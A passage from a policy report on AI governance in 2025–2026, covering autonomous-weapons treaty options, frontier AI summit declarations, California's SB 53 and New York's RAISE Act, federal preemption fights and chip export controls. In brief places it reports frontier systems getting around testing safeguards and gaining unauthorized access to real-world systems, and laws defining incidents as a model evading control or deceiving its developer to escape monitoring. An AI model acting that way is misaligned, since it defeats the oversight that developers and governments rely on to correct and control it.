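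Even countries that have joined a weapons treaty may leave it when they feel threatened. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they would withdraw from the landmine treaty. Any autonomous weapons treaty would face the same difficulty from the start, because the countries closest to Russia are studying how drones have performed in Ukraine and want more of them.

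Autonomous weapons are also harder to ban than mines. Inspectors can recognize a landmine and count the ones in a warehouse. A drone that needs a human to approve each target may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other. By the 1990s many generals thought mines were of limited use, whereas armed forces now expect autonomy to become more valuable, especially where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. A treaty could still set rules on how commanders use these weapons, such as limits on the area and duration of an attack, but outsiders would have trouble checking compliance.

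A treaty without the United States could still have some influence on American weapons, most realistically, it seems, through US allies. France, Germany and Italy all supported a strict negotiating mandate in October 2026. If they joined a treaty, their forces could not use certain weapons in joint operations, and their defense ministries could not buy them. American manufacturers that sell to Europe would have a commercial reason to build in more human control, whatever the Pentagon required. This would work only if large NATO members joined, and Poland's abstention in 2025 suggests that the alliance would divide.

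Supporters could try to start treaty negotiations in several ways. A few governments could invite the others, as Canada and Norway did. The General Assembly could also open negotiations by a majority vote, but states that vote for a resolution do not necessarily want a treaty negotiated in New York. India voted yes in 2025 but still wants the matter to stay in the CCW.

Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to a less familiar option in Article 8 of the CCW. Any member may propose a new protocol, and if a majority of members (currently at least 65) agree, the UN must call a conference to negotiate it. All states could attend, including those outside the convention. More than 70 governments have said they are ready to negotiate, so the threshold looks reachable. But Article 8 also requires a conference to adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention, which governments adopted by consensus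 in 1980. Russia could therefore let the conference meet and then claim a veto over its result.

None of these routes requires US approval to begin, so the American shift has damaged them less than it has damaged the voluntary texts. It may even have made them more attractive. The best reason for staying in the CCW was that a rule accepted by the United States and Russia would be worth waiting for, and it is now harder to imagine either government accepting one. However, the new mandate gives hesitant governments a respectable reason to wait until 2028 before joining anything else. Campaigners who want a separate process sooner will have to persuade France, Germany and others not to wait.

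## International declarations on frontier AI after the 2025 Paris summit

Governments had also been holding summits on frontier AI, separate from those on military AI. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their models. Neither the declaration nor the companies' promises were legally binding. France hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office, and the United States refused to sign the closing statement.

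### The Paris statement

Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the Paris summit declaration, according to ANI (2025), an Indian news agency. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports 64 signatories, including China.

The statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI "for people and the planet" is mostly about those themes. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the governments tied AI to the UN's development goals, favored open models, and listed jobs, the environment and international cooperation among their priorities. They said little about the dangers of advanced models beyond praising the two earlier summits and noting the companies' promises. They proposed no tests or thresholds and did not mention loss of control.

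The French organizers had moved the agenda away from risk well before the US refusal. They renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit. Its central themes were innovation, investment, sustainability and access for all, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). The organizers also hoped to attract investment in European AI companies, and President Emmanuel Macron promoted France's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

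Vice President JD Vance's speech on 11 February came too late to weaken the summit statement. All EU delegations had endorsed it by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). American diplomats may have pressed to weaken earlier drafts, but their government declined to sign the final statement.

### Why the United States and Britain refused

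The US government gave no detailed public objection to the statement, so Vance's speech is the best guide to its reasons. Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety" (*JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, The Spectator). He also warned that large companies may ask for safety rules because the rules keep out smaller competitors. He did not dismiss safety concerns altogether, but argued that they should not come first.

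The point about large companies is partly valid, because small developers find it harder to pay for compliance. In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for regulation, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (Burke, 2026) reported experts' view that the companies appeared to be trying to set the terms of their own oversight. But the Paris statement would not have required anything of any American company. Vance's complaints applied much more to the EU's technology laws, which he also attacked, than to the statement he had been asked to support.

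Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, welcomed Vance's speech as a break with earlier summits, whose tone he called "pessimistic and foreboding". Others quoted in Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025) thought safety rules would help the administration reach its own goals.

Britain gave a different reason from the United States for refusing to sign. Its government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Taken at face value, this means Britain wanted a more substantive statement, whereas the United States wanted less governance. Critics suspected that Britain was following the United States, which Downing Street denied.

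### The New Delhi summit

India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and this time the United States signed the declaration. More than 80 countries endorsed it, including Britain and China. The declaration was voluntary and mostly concerned wider access to AI, skills and economic growth, with general language about secure and trustworthy systems. Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, led the American delegation and told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

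The administration was evidently willing to sign a declaration that promoted AI and created no international oversight. The summit series continued with American participation, but by then it had largely stopped producing texts about dangerous capabilities, which had been its original purpose.

Meanwhile, the UN was setting up its own bodies. That same month, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of a scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The panel presented a preliminary report in July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting in Geneva. The panel warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later said 111 of the countries at the dialogue had never taken part in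 any discussion on AI.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

These efforts focused on risk again in the autumn of 2026, mainly because of what AI systems had done. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wrote that capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems. Norway and Finland headed the list of signatories, which also included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

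The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an international institution to set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

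This was the most demanding of the texts, but the countries that mattered most for carrying it out were missing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed such calls at the UN that week, but wrote in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) that the situation required practical solutions.

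A week later, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) describes it as self-regulation turned into state policy. The commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives reports or can impose penalties.

### The Paris Call

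Macron tried bringing companies and governments together. On 9 November he hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. Six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took part, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

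Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone appear on the list the Dutch government published the next day. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government.

The 2025 Paris statement did not mention loss of control, but the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists it among the risks. The full version commits the signers to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". Policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

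Many of the promises are qualified. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements. On incidents, the signers recognize the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. It sets no common limit on risk, so two companies could get the same alarming test result and one could release its model while the other did not.

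France, Britain and Japan had not joined the September appeal, but all three joined this one. Their support seems to strengthen the idea that a coalition can grow without Washington, though the new text was weaker, replacing mandatory testing with testing where appropriate.

| Text | Governments | Testing of frontier models | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | No requirement | Refused |
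| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | No requirement | Signed |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | Mandatory before release | Did not sign |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries at first, 18 leaders two weeks later | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" | Took part, did not sign |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | G20 members, if they agree | Checks by independent experts | Has reservations |

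### The UN framework and the Manchester Compact

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems.

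Guterres's successor will have to pursue the deadline. The General Assembly could adopt only a non-binding framework. The Security Council can impose binding duties, but the United States has a veto there. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that the summit's own call to action asked mainly for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

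Britain is seeking a global AI agreement through the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the agreement in September and presented Britain as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 30 November he named it the Manchester Compact and set out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

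These aims are not yet rules. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham has until the Manchester summit in November 2027 to get agreement. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggests that this timeline could shift dramatically, judging by Burnham's first four months in office. Britain also plans to seek international agreement before passing a dedicated AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), so it can't yet offer other countries a working example.

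Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico. The comparison is encouraging in that national regulators later turned the G20's 2009 principles into binding rules on banks, but the American government wanted those rules too. In Politico's account, Burnham faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreement within his own government. The G20 can publish a text without the United States, as most members did in Johannesburg in November 2025 when Trump boycotted the summit, but a compact agreed that way would lose the main advantage of using the G20.

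### What agreements without Washington can do

In the short term, such agreements are most useful for preparing common tests. Governments that measure the same danger in different ways can't easily agree on when a model has become too dangerous. The Paris Call relies partly on an international network of government testing bodies, which the United States helped to found in 2024. American technical staff can therefore contribute to common testing methods even while their government rejects international rules.

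Company commitments can also apply where foreign law does not. A French inspector has no right to enter a data center in Texas, but OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to be able to halt training there. That promise depends on each company's willingness to keep it, and a pause that delayed a signer by several months would benefit Google, Meta or any other company that had not signed. The Paris Call also commits companies to standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognized. In the United States, where most frontier models are built, the federal government had set no binding safety standards for training them, a gap that other governments can't fill by signing more declarations.

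Supporters of going ahead anyway argue that smaller powers can create standards which larger ones later adopt. The best evidence is the EU's data protection regulation, which took effect in 2018. Many multinational companies applied parts of it worldwide because running separate systems was expensive, and China borrowed from it for its 2021 privacy law. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the "Brussels effect". There is also some precedent for the United States following a treaty it hasn't joined. It has followed most of the rules in the 1982 Law of the Sea convention since the Reagan administration.

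Britain and South Korea collected safety promises from frontier AI companies in Seoul in 2024, and in 2025 California legally required the largest developers to publish a safety framework. But the Biden administration had supported the Seoul summit, so this example does not show what a coalition can achieve against American opposition.

In most of these cases, following the standard was fairly cheap or gave access to a market. Congress still has not passed a general privacy law, despite the EU's influence on companies. Common test formats and incident reports could spread the same way, because a developer that has already tested a model for European customers loses little by showing the results to others. A limit on training would cost much more, and a developer would have little reason to apply it at home unless its competitors had to as well.

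Macron wants to make agreement with the Paris Call's principles a condition of market access. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, similarly thinks small countries should be able to cut off a model in an emergency as "a condition of the sale". Barbados has little bargaining power alone, but the EU has about 450 million consumers, so companies that refused its condition could lose a lot of revenue. Enforcing the condition would also be expensive for the EU, because European businesses increasingly depend on American models. A rule about sales does not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research. Burnham's main fear is of AI that improves itself without human direction, which a developer could build without selling it to anyone.

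## State AI laws and federal attempts to override them

After Trump revoked Biden's order, Congress passed nothing to replace it, and no federal rule required American developers to disclose how they managed the dangers of frontier models. States could impose their own requirements because they can regulate companies that do business within their borders. California had the most influence because most leading developers have their headquarters there. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's frontier AI law in September 2025, he offered it as a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

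California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, while Biden's order was still in force. Newsom vetoed it after 165 companies and organizations registered their opposition, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. In 2025, opponents of a state law could no longer point to federal rules for the same models.

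### The ten-year moratorium

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main tax and spending bill. Section 43201 of the bill would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, without replacing their rules with federal safety rules. According to *Senate Passes OBBBA Without AI Moratorium, Preserving State Authority*, the ban could have invalidated laws already in force in California and elsewhere.

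The ban was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and Sacks and Kratsios supported it from the White House, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Senator Ted Cruz of Texas that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of rules. Senate rules required everything in the tax bill to concern the budget, so Cruz's committee made the ban a condition of receiving federal money. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* puts the sum at $500 million in new broadband funding.

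The ban drew an unusual mix of opponents. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that a majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, signed a letter against it. State and local lawmakers and AI safety advocates called the ban a gift to an industry that wanted to avoid accountability. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about its effect on state laws on children's safety and privacy. Few of these opponents were thinking mainly about frontier models, and some would probably have opposed a strict law on such models.

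Blackburn briefly agreed with Cruz to cut the ban to five years and exempt some laws. The deal collapsed, and she joined Democrats and another Republican, Susan Collins, in proposing to remove the ban entirely. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. Cruz and other supporters of the ban also voted to remove it once they had lost, so the margin overstates the opposition. Three weeks later the White House tried milder pressure through the AI Action Plan, telling agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds.

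### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, as recorded in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any developer that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

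These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which means the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only incidents that involve one of the following count: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased models and the dangers of models that the company uses only internally. The company publishes summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model, and normally sends the state a confidential summary about internal use every three months.

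All frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and clearly raises catastrophic risk. Employees who assess such risks gain whistleblower protection. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers.

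The legislature let each company set its own safety standard but made it unlawful for a large developer to violate that standard. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. The company can weaken its standard later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The largest fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, so embarrassment may be the greater deterrent.

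New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same thresholds as California's law and similar frameworks, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that New York has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protections. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. The department can write further rules without the legislature, which could make the act stricter.

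New York State Senate's *S. 8828* also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a statement naming their owners and paid a share of the office's costs. This is more like registering a business than licensing a model, because the office does not have to find the model safe first.

### How the legislatures weakened both laws

*SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists the concessions legislators made to the bill's opponents. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made the assessments of internal models confidential. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology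 trade groups opposed it or wanted further changes.

They also narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the final text of SB 53, a developer need not tell California about the theft of a frontier model's weights, even by a foreign intelligence service, unless the theft results in death or injury.

New York made larger concessions. The version the legislature passed in June 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It allowed fines of $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations. A political group funded by AI investors later campaigned against one of the bill's sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores.

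Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to replace it. In her approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The replacement, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the deployment ban and, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), closely followed SB 53.

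Hochul's complaint was partly justified, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model's risk is unreasonable. But the deployment ban and California's audits were the main provisions that would have let outsiders challenge a company's judgment about safety. Without them, both laws mostly make companies' own safety decisions public.

| | Biden's revoked order | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final version |
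|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Training plans | Reported to federal officials | No report | No report |
| Risk tests | Red-team results go to federal officials | Summaries published at release | Summaries published at release |
| Incident reports | No separate duty | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
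| Approval needed before release | No | No | No |
| Who can end it | The president alone | State legislature, Congress or courts | State legislature, Congress or courts |

The federal order gave officials earlier warning and more detail about security, but the state laws give the public more information. The state laws are also harder to undo because no president can end them alone.

### The defense bill and Executive Order 14365

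In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. Trump publicly urged Congress to pass a single federal standard, in that act or in a separate bill. The defense act was attractive because opponents could stop the measure only by holding up military policy. Members of both parties objected anyway, and the leaders left the measure out in early December.

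Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. Its text, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and sets out several ways to put pressure on states in the meantime:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and to declare states with such laws ineligible for certain leftover broadband funds as far as federal law allows.
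- Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws while it receives the money.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are exposed to several of these measures because they consist largely of disclosure duties. The Commerce Department's list had to include any law that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Trump also ordered advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The bill could not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers or the state's own use of AI, but there was no exemption for rules on catastrophic risk. The child safety exemption addressed one of Blackburn's main objections to the moratorium.

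The order does not itself cancel any state law. Preemption must come from the Constitution, a statute, or an agency rule authorized by Congress, and it is doubtful that Congress gave the Federal Communications Commission authority over AI models. EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, despite the threats.

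### The dispute over one national rule

Supporters of preemption say that 50 sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and slow the United States in a race with its adversaries. In the December order, Trump added that some states force developers to build ideological bias into models and that some regulate conduct beyond their borders.

The complaint about start-ups barely applies to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because their main duties cover only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The two laws also conflict little, since New York rewrote its act to match California's. Both let state officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, though Davis Polk points out that no such standard exists. The complaint is more convincing about state AI laws as a whole. Reason counted nearly 100 in force in July 2025 and nearly 1,000 more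 proposals.

The objection that state laws have effects beyond state borders is harder to answer. A developer is unlikely to write one safety framework for California and another for Ohio, so California legislators in effect choose the rule for Ohio too. Defenders of state laws reply that Congress could write a national rule at any time, and that until it does, preemption would leave no rule at all. Republican governors defended the states' right to act, while safety advocates cared more about having some binding law, whether state or federal.

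### Courts and Congress in 2026

The Justice Department set up its task force, as AI Law Wiki's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* records. Colorado has been the test case in court, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, published in October 2026. Trump's order had singled out the state's law on "algorithmic discrimination", which covers biased decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. A ruling on that law would not necessarily decide whether laws about catastrophic risk survive.

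Precedents offer some support to both sides of a constitutional challenge to SB 53. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. That ruling weakens the argument that SB 53 unlawfully regulates interstate commerce. But in 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report on how they moderate certain content. A developer could argue that requiring a safety framework is similar. California would answer that SB 53 asks for facts about dangerous products, not opinions on contested speech.

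In Congress, proposals to preempt state AI laws began to include federal requirements for developers. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

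On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national standards for risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that depend on a developer's size. Obernolte said it would give developers clear rules.

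People who want limits on frontier AI could reasonably accept federal preemption of state laws in exchange for federal duties. The 2025 moratorium offered them nothing in return for giving up the state laws, whereas the FRONTIER Act would bring back the independent audits that California had dropped. But Congress could later weaken the federal duties, as both state legislatures did with theirs, and keep the preemption.

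Congress had passed neither proposal by early December 2026, and both will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless members reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but think a federal standard could follow. Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override his veto.

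### Why states can't do the same for military AI

States have no comparable power over military AI. California, for example, could not require the military to keep a human in charge of a drone. The Constitution gives authority over the armed forces to Congress and the president, and the Supreme Court has held since 1819 that states may not control the operations of the federal government.

Suing the manufacturer would not easily get around this. In a 1988 case about a Marine pilot who drowned in a helicopter, the Supreme Court held that state law generally can't make a contractor liable for a design flaw if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

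Both frontier laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The Pentagon now wants "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, so a state that tried to restrict military uses by regulating developers would face obstacles in both its own law and the Constitution.

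States can still bar their police from arming robots or drones. They may also learn something about the models the military buys, because developers often sell the same models to businesses and must publish risk summaries for them. But those summaries would not show how often a model misidentifies a target, or whether an officer has time to check its answer before a strike.

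## Chip export controls from 2025 to the 2026 defense bill

The federal government does have one strong legal power over frontier AI, the power to decide who abroad may buy AI chips. Export controls require a government license to sell listed goods to certain countries or buyers. Congress gave the president this power long ago, so officials can tighten or loosen the rules without a new law. The Biden administration began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Trump inherited those rules.

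### How chip controls affect frontier AI

Developers train frontier models by running tens of thousands of specialized chips, or more, together for weeks or months. Few companies can supply these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print their finest features. Because this industry depends on American technology, US rules can also cover sales by foreign companies. Algorithms and data are much harder to control, since anyone who has a copy can make another.

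Supporters of chip controls have two aims, which they often mention together. One is to slow China by leaving its companies and armed forces with less computing power than their American rivals. The other is to make limits on AI verifiable. If governments ever agreed to cap the size of training runs, inspectors would need to know where large groups of chips are and roughly how their owners are using them. Inspectors could in principle learn this, because a cluster big enough for frontier training fills a large building and draws as much power as a small city.

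The second aim matters more to people who worry about losing control of AI, since a verified limit could apply to both American and Chinese developers. But most members of Congress who support chip controls are thinking about the first aim.

Engineers have proposed a fairly simple way to check a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the server receives the reply within two milliseconds of sending the message, the chip must be within 300 kilometers. The check could reveal that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia had left the region. It could not show who was using the chip or whether they were training a model, so verifying a limit on training would require other tools.

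### From the diffusion rule to the H200

A week before Trump took office in January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have extended chip licensing to the whole world, with almost no limits for 18 close allies and partners, caps on chip imports for about 120 other countries, and a continued block on China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes. It would also have required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order.

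The diffusion rule served both aims. Caps on other countries would have made it harder for Chinese companies to get chips through those countries, and the licenses would have given officials a record of where large clusters were being built. But many of the capped countries were friendly to the United States and resented being placed in the second tier. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client guide, attributes this partly to protests from industry and allied governments. BIS promised a replacement but did not say what it would contain, and companies spent the next 18 months unsure which parts of the old rule still applied.

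The administration also changed its mind about the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to stay just within limits set in 2023. The H20 computes slowly but has fast memory, which makes it better for running models than for training them. In April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the chip to China, which stopped the sales. In July they said they would grant licenses, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. The payment did not appear to make the chip any less useful to the Chinese military. The reversal had little effect because Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20 and discouraged local companies from buying it.

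Permission to sell the H200 was a much larger concession. Trump announced it in December 2025, this time for a 25 percent share. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but it is six to seven times as fast as the H20 and works well for training. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. Exporters had to show that the sales would not leave American customers short of chips, and could send China at most half as many chips of a given type as they sold in the United States.

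The House Foreign Affairs Committee found that by 11 May BIS had cleared 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That was about a quarter of the number Nvidia and AMD had requested. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000 and Baidu 43,000. The Pentagon has identified all three as having ties to the Chinese military.

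A developer with that many H200s in one cluster could complete 10^26 operations in three to four days at the efficiency typical of large training runs. However, the licenses were spread over many companies, and approval did not guarantee a sale. Nvidia described its shipments as "limited", and by mid-November 2026 it had stopped sending H200s to China despite holding approvals.

### Chinese companies and overseas data centers

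Chinese companies could also use better chips outside China, in at least two ways. They could buy them through foreign subsidiaries, which may have been how some acquired Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. In June 2026, officials issued guidance to close this gap (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). Companies could also rent computing power from a data center in a country such as Singapore or Malaysia. Export controls mainly cover shipments of goods, and no chip is shipped to a company that rents one over the internet.

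Officials had known about renting for years, but it became a scandal in autumn 2026 because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that uses advanced chips to provide computing power to Chinese firms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down amid allegations of an affair with a Megaspeed executive, and returned by late November after Trump vouched for him. Nash (2026) reported in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that federal investigators were examining whether anyone had unlawfully rerouted chips, and that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms. The Justice Department said on 3 December that it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

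By then the cabinet was openly divided. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites anonymous sources who said that Trump had approved new curbs three times, but that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had delayed them. Four days after that story, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of Lutnick's department, published a rule on remote access. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

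The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips anywhere if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Anyone who already has the chips also needs a license to start serving such customers. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

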